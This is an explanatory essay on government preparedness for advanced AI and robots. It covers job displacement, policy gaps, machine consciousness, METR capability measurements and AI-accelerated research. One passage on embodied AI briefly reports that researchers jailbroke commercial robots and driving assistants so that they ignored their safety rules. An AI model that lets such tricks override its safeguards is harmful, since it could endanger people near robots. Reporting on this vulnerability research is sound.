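# Government preparedness for the social effects of advanced AI and robots

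## What does it mean for a government to prepare for advanced AI?

A government prepares for advanced AI by working in advance to detect, soften and respond to the disruptions it might cause. For example, a statistics office might start counting the jobs that firms hand over to software, or a health service might rehearse a week without its computers. The disruptions officials and researchers consider include large job losses among office workers, robots taking over warehouse and care work, cyberattacks that AI makes easier to mount, and a shift in national income from wages to the owners of machines. Some of these have begun on a small scale and others may never happen, but governments have to spend money and pass laws before they know which ones will happen.

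The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may lock in measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to harm.

### The technology and its spread

Advanced AI means general-purpose AI systems at or near the frontier of capability, and the more capable ones that developers expect to follow. A chess program only plays chess, but a general-purpose model can draft a contract, write software and answer questions about chemistry, and businesses adapt it to uses its developer never planned for. Such a model becomes an AI agent when it has tools and permission to use them, so that it can create files, act on websites and pass work to other programs with little supervision. The UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science)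 supports the government's chief scientific adviser. Its *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) counts only the most capable general-purpose systems when it measures capability, but includes slightly weaker models when it measures adoption, because organisations use those widely too.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people at most or all cognitive tasks, and the difference between "most" and "all" matters a good deal. Bengio and colleagues use the term only for a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, set a lower threshold of most economically useful cognitive work. By that definition, they find it plausible that AGI could emerge between 2030 and 2040 or earlier, though they stress the uncertainty. A 1997 definition from the field of international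 security, quoted in METR's *AGI*, covers systems usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations".

A system that could do the work of a bookkeeper, a paralegal and a call-centre agent, but could not design an original experiment, would arguably be AGI by the economic definition but not by the strict one. Bookkeepers would lose their jobs either way. In a House of Lords debate of January 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026), one speaker complained that governments, companies and researchers use the term for a huge variety of things, and listed a shared definition as the first requirement for safe AI. Until there is one, a forecast of AGI means little unless it defines the term, and officials are probably better off planning around what systems can do than around whether they count as AGI.

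AGI concerns cognitive work, but much work is physical. Embodied AI is AI that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine such as a robot, vehicle or drone. Self-driving taxis are a familiar example. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) also includes machines that deliver packages, patrol public spaces as guards and look after people in elder-care homes. It describes embodied AI as the overlap of two older technologies. Classical robots, such as the jointed arms on a car assembly line, have bodies but lack autonomy and the ability to reason, while software agents, such as virtual assistants, can reason and plan but have no bodies. A machine that combines the two can take an instruction in ordinary language and work out how to carry it out in a kitchen it has never seen. Much of the recent progress comes from vision-language-action models, which control a robot roughly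 as a chatbot writes a sentence, by predicting the next item in a sequence that mixes images and words. The paper cites robots that unpacked groceries with little prior context.

Robots that run on AI models also have the models' weaknesses. People can trick chatbots into ignoring their safety rules, a practice called jailbreaking, and researchers have shown that the same trick works on commercially available four-legged robots and driving assistants. If a model misidentifies an object, a robot may act on the mistake rather than just give a wrong answer. Unlike a fixed security camera, a robot also carries its sensors wherever it goes, including into bedrooms. However, batteries, on-board computing power and a limited range of motion restrict robots in ways that don't apply to chatbots. Perlo and colleagues acknowledge that the term "embodied AI" is partly marketing and that the field grew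 out of ordinary robotics. Newer robots can work in more places and do more tasks because, unlike an assembly-line arm, they increasingly do not need a factory arranged around them.

Physical deployment is the use of embodied AI in real workplaces, streets and homes, rather than in laboratories or demonstrations. A robot that unloads lorries every night for a paying firm counts as deployment, but a humanoid robot finishing a half-marathon is a demonstration. Only deployment changes people's jobs. Moving from demonstration to deployment can take a long time, partly because models that learn in simulation often work poorly in the real world, which engineers call the reality gap. Even in the two GO-Science scenarios where AI displaces the most office workers, large-scale automation of physical labour lags behind that of cognitive work because of liability, reliability, safety standards and cost.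 It looks increasingly likely to arrive only by 2040.

Diffusion is the spread of a technology into use, which may trail its invention by years. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, and that in some countries more than half the population uses AI, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share probably remains below 10%. The technology is much the same in all these places, so its invention cannot explain the difference. Governments can also be late to adopt a technology. *The AI Adoption Gap*, by the research group Forethought, argues that the US federal government has fallen behind the private sector in adopting AI, and that a widening gap would leave it unable to respond well to the dangers AI creates.

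### Prevention, promotion and preparation

Governments pursue three aims with their AI policies, and often combine them in speeches and ministries. The first is to prevent dangerous AI from being built or misused, for example by testing a model for help with biological weapons before its developer releases it. The second is to promote the building and use of AI through subsidies, data centres and lighter rules. The third is to prepare society, including benefit systems, hospitals, courts, training colleges and the electricity grid, on the assumption that some version of the technology will arrive, with its faults. RAND, the American research organisation, similarly argues that national advantage depends less on how developers build models than on how and where people deploy them. It looks for precedents in civil defence and in the preparations against terrorism after September 11, 2001.

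An exchange in the House of Lords on 22 January 2026 shows how easily the aims can be confused. In the record reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), the answer to a question about the UK's preparedness focuses on the Sovereign AI Unit, which has £500 million to back British start-ups and help them become "national AI champions". A domestic AI industry may well make a country more resilient if foreign suppliers cut it off, but it does not help a call-centre worker whose employer has just bought a voice agent. The next speaker, Baroness Ritchie, asked about the government's promise to consult and legislate on AGI and superintelligence, which concerns prevention.

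Keeping these aims separate is useful because a policy can serve one and hurt another. Subsidies that speed up adoption give workers less time to adjust, while strict licensing of models allows more time but may slow growth. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that preparation avoids this trade-off. It recommends that the federal government build the ability to anticipate AI risks, change policy quickly and contain incidents. It argues that none of this requires heavy regulation and that all of it protects innovation, since a single disaster could set back AI as the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl set back nuclear power. The argument is persuasive for the national security risks it covers, namely autonomous cyberweapons, biological weapons and malfunctions that cause massive damage, but the paper says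 little about workers. An opinion column in Mint, *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*, finds the same imbalance in the White House's Super Intelligence Force, whose head is tasked with planning responses to threats, and calls for equal attention to retraining and support for people who lose their jobs.

### A warehouse buys robots

Suppose a warehouse with 300 pickers buys a fleet of robots that can find items on shelves and pack them. Product regulation covers the robots. According to Perlo and colleagues, the EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation requires machines to pass safety tests before they are sold in the EU. Its requirements range from emergency stops to protection against trapping a person inside, and it bars machines from acting outside their defined task and movement space. If a robot injures someone despite these rules, a court decides who pays.

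Even if the robots work perfectly, pass inspection and hurt nobody, the warehouse may need only 120 pickers a year later. Perlo and colleagues point out that this kind of economic harm can come from systems that work "too well", so testing will not catch it. Preparation therefore begins with asking whether anyone outside the company knew the job losses were coming, how much notice the pickers got, and whether they can reach other work on the same bus route. It also means asking whether anybody makes up part of the gap if the next job pays a third less.

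Current law addresses few of them. Perlo and colleagues judge that the US WARN Act, which requires larger employers to give notice of mass layoffs, and the UK's Employment Rights Act 1996 offer only limited protection. They also graded how well existing policy in the US, the EU and the UK covers each risk from classical robots, self-driving vehicles and software agents. Physical harm had at least partial coverage for all three technologies, while job displacement, inequality and the concentration of power had a significant lack of coverage for all three. The grades are the researchers' own judgements and don't include China, whose written policy has since gone further. Its State Council's 18-point plan, described in Rai's *What's inside China's 18-point plan to protect workers from AI job losses?* (2026), encourages companies that introduce AI on a large scale to observe an "unemployment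 buffer period". During this period, they would warn affected staff and help them retrain, move to another post or find work elsewhere. The plan only encourages this, however, so a warehouse with thin margins may choose not to do it.

It can also be hard to prove that someone lost a job because of a machine. Perlo and colleagues want governments to draft assistance schemes now and to settle who would qualify, including what evidence they would need. But if our warehouse lost a big customer in the same year it brought in robots, it would be hard to tell which of the 180 departed pickers the robots had replaced. Requiring proof will exclude deserving people, but without that requirement the scheme is simply unemployment insurance.

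### Five kinds of preparatory measure

Governments can prepare in five ways: planning, monitoring, cushioning the effects, setting rules for machines, and responding to emergencies. *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, uses a similar scheme for employment policy alone: brakes, steers, buffers and shifts.

Planning means working out in advance what the government would do in several different futures, which is the purpose of GO-Science's scenarios. A transport department might check whether its programme for training lorry drivers still makes sense in each of them. Monitoring means collecting the data that would show a change under way. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026) describes a joint research organisation of the Treasury and the science department that will measure AI's effects on productivity, jobs and growth.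 The institute does not set policy, so its findings will help the warehouse pickers only if another department acts on them.

Cushioning covers measures that reduce the harm to people, such as notice, retraining, benefits and help for those whose wages fall. The Chinese buffer period is one example. In the US, much of the recent effort comes from outside the federal government. In *AI is plowing through the workplace*, Boak (2026) reports on RAISE US, a bipartisan nonprofit that is starting with more than $500 million for education and training and works mainly with states and large employers. He describes the country as having rushed ahead with AI without much of a plan for job losses.

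Setting rules for machines counts as preparation, and not just the product regulation set aside in the warehouse example, when the rules are ready before the machines arrive. Perlo and colleagues warn that nobody has yet built a proper process for certifying robots that move freely through private homes, and that it is unclear which regulator would do it. A government that settles these questions now, along with who is liable for accidents, will not have to improvise after a fatal one.

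Emergency response deals with shocks that unfold in hours. At the end of November 2026 Andy Burnham, the UK prime minister, told MPs that a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, had probably relied on AI tools. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports him saying that the government had prepared for such a case and took services offline as a precaution, that payments continued, and that there was no evidence the attackers had obtained personal data. This is the government's own early account, and the investigation is still open. It does at least show why officials have to plan ahead, since they cannot decide which services to switch off, or how to keep paying pensioners, once an attack has started.

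Bengio and colleagues group much the same measures by whether they help a society resist a shock, absorb it, recover from it or adapt afterwards. In the labour market, early warning of at-risk occupations would count as resistance, unemployment insurance as absorption, reskilling as recovery and lifelong learning as adaptation. They add that there is little concrete evidence on how well most such measures work against shocks from AI. The case for them therefore rests largely on experience with floods, epidemics and past factory closures.

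### How the subject reached governments

In 2023, governments worried mostly about dangerous models. GO-Science consulted more than 50 experts between April and September of that year on what frontier AI might do by 2030. In November, the UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report. Further summits followed in Seoul, Paris and India. Specialist bodies were also set up, including the UK's AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the EU AI Office and a UN scientific panel. Late in 2025, Negele and colleagues were still arguing that Europe needed a preparedness plan. Institutions concerned with work followed in 2026. Britain got the AI Economics Institute, and the US got the Commission on AI and the Future of the American Workforce, hosted by the American Enterprise Institute and the Urban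 Institute and chaired by former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo and former Speaker of the House Paul Ryan. By September, according to the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the UK had a minister for AI attending Cabinet. By November, the White House had its Super Intelligence Force and China's State Council had its employment plan. At the end of that month, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, "to unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely". He told MPs that he was "extremely relieved" to have put an AI minister in the Cabinet, though he had needed persuading.

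## Why would AI change society whether or not machines have minds?

The new institutes and committees can start work without deciding whether machines are conscious, because most of the disruptions they must address do not depend on the answer. If a warehouse brings in robots and lets 180 pickers go, the pickers lose the same wages whether or not the robots feel anything. Consciousness here means what philosophers call phenomenal consciousness, the subjective side of experience, such as what it feels like to taste chocolate or have a toothache.

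AI affects society through the tasks machines perform, the cost of running them, and the number of people and firms that use them. A machine can do a task cheaply in thousands of workplaces without any inner experience. The range of tasks machines can do is growing, and robots and vehicles are extending it into physical work. Governments should therefore expect large effects, and they can prepare now while scientists and philosophers still disagree about machine minds.

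The claim about growth is the only reason given to expect large effects, and it has to be tested by measurement. The rest of the argument shows only that a lack of minds would not by itself prevent machines from changing society a great deal.

### From Turing to Harari

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science, replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said in a lecture that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet out of emotions it felt, and knew that it had written it. Turing replied that, on the most extreme version of this view, nobody could be sure that other people think either, since the only way to be sure would be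 to be those people. He noted that, in practice, people politely assume that others think.

Turing then imagined an examiner asking a sonnet-writing machine why it compared someone to a summer's day and not a winter's day. The machine answers that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day, and defends its answer when the examiner brings up Christmas. Turing thought that if the answers stayed that good, Jefferson would stop dismissing them as an easy trick. He accepted that consciousness was mysterious, but held that he could answer his own question without solving the mystery first. His question was about success in a game, which is very different from jobs and public services, but his method of asking what the machine does and leaving what it feels for later works for those too.

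Turing also described a "heads in the sand" objection that thinking machines would have dreadful consequences, so we should hope that machines cannot think. He thought people who felt this way needed consolation more than an argument. He didn't mention that the hope is also misplaced because, if the consequences come from what machines do, proving that machines cannot think would not prevent any of them.

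The line people quote most often is from the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1984), who in *The threats to computing science* called the question of whether machines can think "about as relevant as the question of whether Submarines Can Swim". People now use the remark to mean that a submarine crosses the ocean whether or not we call that swimming. Dijkstra was making a narrower complaint, in a keynote lecture to other computer scientists, that the founders of the field (he named Turing and John von Neumann) had left it confused about its own subject. He was not predicting that computers would transform society, and much of the lecture mocks people who expected them to.

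In *Human Compatible*, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell describes a thought experiment, which *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk* (VanRullen, 2025) quotes. You study a program's code and conclude that running it will destroy humanity. Then you learn that the code will also produce consciousness when it runs. Russell thinks this should not change your prediction. But the example assumes that you can predict the outcome from the code, in which case no further fact could matter. Nobody can make such a prediction for a large AI model, so if a real system had feelings, that might be a useful clue to how it would behave.

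VanRullen, a French researcher who works on both brains and AI, makes the argument more carefully by treating intelligence and consciousness as two separate scales. He defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. If someone made today's AI more conscious and changed nothing else, he suggests, the result would be a conscious system with the intelligence of a cockroach or a mouse, and it would be no more dangerous than before. He expects readers to dispute his claim that today's systems rank low on intelligence, and the claim looks harder to defend as systems improve, but the separation of the two scales does not depend on it. VanRullen is writing about human extinction, but the same separation applies to a payroll system, which can replace clerks without becoming any more conscious.

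In Klein's interview *Yuval Harari*, the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari distinguished intelligence, the ability to solve problems, from consciousness, the ability to feel things. He said mammals solve problems by feeling their way through them, but computers may be reaching intelligence without feeling. He added that AI would not need to do anything spectacular to replace most workers, because most people's jobs require only fairly narrow skills. A robot that could compete with a hunter-gatherer would be much harder to build than one that drives a taxi.

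Harari has also suggested how machines without minds could change politics. In a talk published as Carnegie Council's *Homo Deus* (2017), he said that twentieth-century states, including dictatorships, paid for schools, vaccinations and hospitals because they needed millions of soldiers and factory workers. If machines did the fighting and the work, states would lose that incentive. This history is debatable, since rich democracies also spend heavily on pensioners, who do neither, presumably in part because pensioners vote. Harari presented the idea as a possibility, not a forecast. He noted that North and South Korea had access to the same electricity but used it so differently that the contrast is visible from space. If he is right that choices matter this much, governments have more reason to prepare.

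Official bodies mostly set aside the question of machine consciousness without saying so. Bengio and colleagues define AGI without requiring that it have experiences, and Britain's AI Economics Institute can do its measuring without that requirement. Mark Gubrud, who wrote the 1997 definition of AGI, was unusually explicit in adding that such systems would not have to be conscious. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, writes in an essay of his own, which VanRullen quotes, that it is not clear that AGI would need consciousness, and that the capabilities and intentions of very advanced systems will matter most.

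### Does inner experience really make no difference?

A calculator clearly works without inner experience, but it is less clear that a machine could do everything people do without it. VanRullen considers the possibility that some abilities require consciousness, which he calls "conscious supremacy". The candidates include general reasoning, forming new concepts and monitoring one's own thinking. If he is right, companies that keep enlarging unconscious models will eventually reach a limit, and they will get past it only by building conscious ones, deliberately or by accident. Consciousness would then affect how far AI advances and how soon.

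People who forecast AI progress should take seriously the possibility that it depends on consciousness, but this matters much less to a labour ministry. The ministry can see from tests and company accounts whether progress stalls or systems start doing the work of senior engineers. It does not need to know whether consciousness explains the result.

VanRullen thinks that consciousness requires grounding, which means learned links between words, sights, sounds and actions. A person knows chocolate from having seen, smelled and eaten it, while a language model knows mainly which words occur near the word "chocolate". On this view, today's models are not conscious because they lack grounding. A body that acts in the world is one way to acquire it, and VanRullen notes that embodiment seems to matter for both intelligence and consciousness. This complicates the separation between AI's social effects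 and the question of machine consciousness, because the robots that might take over warehouse and care work could also be the machines for which the possibility of consciousness is hardest to dismiss. He presents the need for grounding as a reasonable but unproven assumption, and some theories imply that no program running on ordinary chips could be conscious, with or without a body.

In some jobs, the worker's inner life is arguably part of what the customer pays for. Klein pressed Harari on this, arguing that people could already learn yoga from a computer or read the books instead of going to university, but mostly don't because they like being around other people. Harari replied that computers would soon read emotions better than people can, using faces, voices and sensors on the body. This doesn't quite answer the objection, because even if a machine detected a patient's fear perfectly,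 the patient might still want to talk to someone who has been afraid. Turing similarly wrote in 1950 that a machine's inability to enjoy strawberries and cream would make it harder for a person and a machine to be friends in the way that two people are.

The demand for nurses, teachers and therapists may depend on whether people think a machine doing the same job has a mind, and on how much they will pay for a worker who has one. A preference for workers with minds protects some jobs better than others. A company that processes insurance claims has no reason to care whether whatever processes them has a mind. A care home may replace its night staff with cheaper machines even if every resident would prefer a person, because the residents don't set the budget.

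Klein also asked why a machine without feelings or biological drives would want to solve problems at all. Machines can affect society without wanting anything, because the employers who use them have the motive. For example, a warehouse owner who wants boxes packed can use a robot to pack them.

### Capability that nobody uses

A different objection is that capability by itself changes little. A model that can do a paralegal's work has no effect on the paralegals at a law firm that never buys it, and many technologies have taken decades to spread. Harari's 2017 forecast about self-driving vehicles is a reason for caution. He said the only argument was whether they would become common in five, ten or fifteen years, and that they would push taxi, lorry and bus drivers out of work. Nearly ten years later, self-driving taxis carry paying passengers in some cities, but millions of people still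 drive for a living.

In his submarine lecture, Dijkstra attacked the "fundamental dogma" that machines can do whatever people do, better and cheaper. One of his examples was COBOL, a programming language whose main original purpose was to do away with programmers. Fifteen years later, he said, 80% of the world's programmers were using it. A tool that makes work easier can increase the amount of work people want done, and predictions of job losses based on the tasks AI can perform need to account for this.

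Some of his other examples suggest the opposite. He complained that the manuscripts people wrote on word processors were invariably the worst he had to review, yet the machines sold by the million. When he tried in June to order a telephone for September, the clerk was astonished, because the computer would drop the order after 30 days. These machines did the job badly, but organisations bought them anyway and customers had to adjust. Firms can replace staff with something worse if it is cheap enough, so a government that waits for AI to match a good human worker before it prepares may wait too long.

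The argument from capability survives this objection if it also covers cost and use, which people who quote the submarine line often leave out. How widely AI must be used to matter depends on the kind of disruption. Job losses on a national scale require thousands of firms to buy AI, install it and reorganise around it, which takes years and shows up in statistics, whereas a cyberattack requires only one capable group. If AI tools did help the people who attacked the Department for Work and Pensions in November, the number of British firms that had adopted AI made no difference to them. Slow adoption therefore gives governments more time to help displaced workers, but very little extra time to protect benefit payments.

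### When people believe that machines have minds

Beliefs about whether machines have inner experience affect society even if the experience itself has no direct effect. Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, has warned of "social ruptures" between people convinced that AI systems are sentient and people equally convinced that they are not. Lucius Caviola, a researcher who studies how people judge the moral status of animals and machines, expects AI rights to become a divisive political issue. Neither view depends on any machine being conscious, because a dispute can split families and political parties even when one side is entirely mistaken.

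Some of the effects have already begun on a small scale. VanRullen cites documented cases of psychosis that chatbots seem to have brought on, particularly in users with existing mental health conditions. He also cites online support groups for the people affected. He worries that users might harm themselves or others to serve what they believe are the AI's interests, and that attachment to companion machines could crowd out human relationships. Such cases don't establish how common the problem is.

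Experts are unlikely to settle for the public whether machines have minds any time soon. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, maintains that current language models are conscious, while other researchers hold that no silicon computer could be, whatever program it runs. Ordinary language may change before the science does. Turing predicted that by the end of the twentieth century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. That took somewhat longer than he predicted, but software now routinely displays the word "thinking" while a user waits for an answer, and hardly anyone objects.

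Governments will face these beliefs as legal demands. At Davos in January 2026, Harari asked leaders whether their countries would recognise AI systems as legal persons, able to own property, file lawsuits and run businesses. According to Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he warned that countries that put off the decision would find that others had made it for them. A machine doesn't need a mind to be a legal person, since companies are legal persons without having one. A parliament could decide on practical grounds that an AI system may not hold a bank account, for instance because it would make fraud harder to trace. But campaigners on both sides will probably argue about whether AI systems have minds, and a minister who has prepared only the practical case will struggle to answer them.

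All of this suggests that whether machines have minds does matter to AI's social effects, but governments can still prepare early. They can survey what people believe about AI just as they survey how many firms use it, and they can plan for the consequences of a belief without knowing whether it is true. Advising the public is harder because, as VanRullen points out, the right advice depends on whether AI systems have feelings. If chatbots have none, governments should help users see this, and if some AI systems do have them, governments should persuade people to treat those systems better. A health department that said no AI could possibly feel anything would be claiming more than researchers know. It could say that a chatbot's statements about its feelings are poor evidence, because training encourages models to talk about themselves as people do.

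### If some machines could suffer

A being has moral status if its interests matter for their own sake. Most people think dogs have it and cars do not. If some AI systems had it, measures that look harmless today might be morally wrong. VanRullen warns that treating conscious systems as mindless tools could cause needless suffering, and that mistreatment might make an otherwise safe system dangerous to people. He also notes that consciousness need not involve pleasure or pain, so a machine could conceivably have experiences without being able to suffer.

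Most preparatory measures would still be worth taking if machines turned out to be sentient. Counting job losses, requiring firms to give notice, making up part of a displaced worker's wages and fitting robots with emergency stops all protect people. The measures at risk are those that depend on using machines without limit, such as subsidies for replacing human staff with as many AI workers as possible and budgets that rely on machine labour to pay for an ageing population. An emergency plan that involves deleting every copy of a dangerous system would also raise a moral question, though most people would probably favour deletion if lives were at stake.

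A finding about machines' moral status could also affect employment through the law, even though inner experience has no effect on how fast a robot packs boxes. If a law limited how long companies could run certain systems, or required checks on their welfare, those systems would cost more to use, so fewer firms would buy them and fewer people would lose their jobs.

Governments have some experience of legislating for minds they don't fully understand. Britain's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act of 2022 covers crabs, lobsters and octopuses, which Parliament included after Birch led a review of the evidence for the government. The review had to show only that the evidence was strong enough to justify some protection, not that lobsters feel pain. This precedent is helpful but limited, because AI systems may have learned to describe pain from human writing, a problem scientists didn't face when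 they studied how injured lobsters behave. AI systems can also be copied quickly in large numbers, so a mistake about them in either direction could be far larger.

Governments can therefore make most kinds of preparation without a theory of consciousness, but they have good reason to fund research on one. VanRullen calls for a surge of funding for work on both natural and artificial consciousness, but reports that the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel expects the results to come too late. If Schwitzgebel is right, finance ministries will have to decide how far to rely on machine labour before anyone knows whether it harms the machines. A pension system that depended on that labour would be very hard to change afterwards.

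## How fast are AI capability and physical deployment growing?

AI systems are improving quickly at computer work whose results a program can check, and less reliably at work that calls for judgement. Robots and driverless vehicles are spreading more slowly, and most firms still make little use of advanced AI. Governments need to measure these trends separately, because progress in one area is a poor guide to progress in the others.

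### How researchers measure capability

The best-known measure of growth in AI capability comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model is expected to succeed with a given reliability. The current version of the measure uses more than a hundred software tasks.

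Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the time horizon because ordinary benchmark scores are a poor guide to real-world use. They timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, then had AI models attempt the same ones. The models nearly always succeeded at tasks that took people a few minutes and usually failed at tasks that took many hours. For each model, they fitted a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve and is shorter.

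A model with a five-hour horizon may need only minutes for a task that takes a person five hours, but it fails about half the time, so an employer can't hand over every such job. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a shorter account of the same work, suggests that agents can often do each step but struggle to string many steps together.

Time horizons have grown so fast that forecasters have trouble keeping up. In January 2026, when the leading model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported that METR had put the horizon of its successor, Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, and she called her own forecast much too conservative.

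But she did not take the 12 hours literally, because the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's suite contained few very long tasks, and its researchers had only estimated how long many of those take humans, not measured it. The model also failed so few tasks that its limit was hard to locate. Shorter estimates look more reliable. When METR (2026) changed its test suite in January and re-estimated 14 models, the new values generally fell within the old margins of error.

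Doublings of an AI time horizon can reflect different gains in ability, even when the horizon is measured accurately. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. This makes part of the early growth look less impressive, but it also means that models now doubling their horizons at several hours are making real gains in ability.

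In November 2026 METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, in an update titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review report, some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse when a task needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

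The likely explanation is that developers train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and so works best where a computer can check success automatically, as it can for code and mathematics. Nobody can check within seconds whether a new research direction was a good choice, or whether a manager handled a dispute well. Much office work is like this, so time horizons on software tasks probably overstate how soon AI could take over a whole job.

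### How much faster are the developers themselves moving?

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, is a broader measure that combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, keeps its own version. METR used that version in an 11-week investigation at the company that ended in October 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), which amounts to roughly two years of progress in one.

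Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes METR's wider estimate that progress on well-defined tasks had about doubled in speed, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the change. It attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research, but was very uncertain about that share. It also warned that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

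Outsiders cannot check much of the evidence that AI research and development is accelerating at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that publishing what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster. His reason is plausible, but the redactions leave governments relying on METR's judgement about the most important parts of the case.

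The autumn update of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that agents need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain serious mistakes.

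The technology writer Ramez Naam uses data of this kind in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks and leave out the messiness of real work. He finds that the gap between forecasts and real tasks, measured at 80% success, widened between June and October. He is right that benchmarks overstate how well AI currently does real work. METR's benchmark put Opus 4.6 at 12 hours in early 2026, yet in October OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of its two-to-four-hour tasks. But OpenAI's figures also show that success on those tasks doubled in seven months. A finance ministry would do better to plan from the real-work figures and expect them to change quickly.

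### Could AI speed up its own development?

If AI systems do more of the research that improves AI, each generation might help to produce the next one faster. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (September 2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, conclude from preliminary evidence that this could lead to an "intelligence explosion", in which years of progress take months or less. Some of the group work for OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, which know the research process well but also gain when people believe that their products are about to become far more powerful.

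AI software can improve faster than hardware because engineers can put a better program to work almost immediately, while new chips and factories take years. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems could do everything a human researcher does, one leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least several million top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. The AI researchers would find ways to run the same AI on less computing power, so the company could run still more of them.

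Ideas also get harder to find, which works against the loop. The outcome depends mainly on *r*, the returns to research effort, which compares how much extra research effort speeds up progress with how much harder each advance makes the next one. If *r* is below 1, the loop fades; if it is exactly 1, progress continues at the same pace; and if it is above 1, progress accelerates.

Economists often write the growth of software quality, *A*, as *dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ*, where *E* is research effort, *λ* measures how much extra effort helps, and *β* measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Once AI does all the research, *E* grows in proportion to *A*, so the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A^(λ−β)*. This rate rises over time only if *λ* is greater than *β*, or equivalently, if *r = λ/β* is greater than 1.

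The available estimates average 1.40 for *λ* and 1.01 for *β*. The difference, 0.39, implies that each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as today.

The evidence for these figures is thin. The central estimates of *r* for three subfields run from 1.2 to 1.9, but two of the three uncertainty ranges extend well below 1. Researchers also made these estimates while computing power was growing rapidly, so they may have credited software with gains that came from bigger computers. Chan and colleagues accept that this would bias the estimates upwards. They also list other obstacles, including a shortage of data, tasks that are hard to automate and training runs that can last three months or more. The limited data on computing power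 suggest that if experiments must grow as fast as the largest models, software alone could not produce an explosion.

Automated AI research has not yet become a loop that sustains itself without more staff or computing power. Chan and colleagues state that its productivity gains remain below the necessary threshold, though they think newer systems are probably approaching it. Anthropic's doubling is a speed-up with people in charge, since its researchers told METR that they use AI mainly as an assistant. OpenAI likewise describes people as central to its research.

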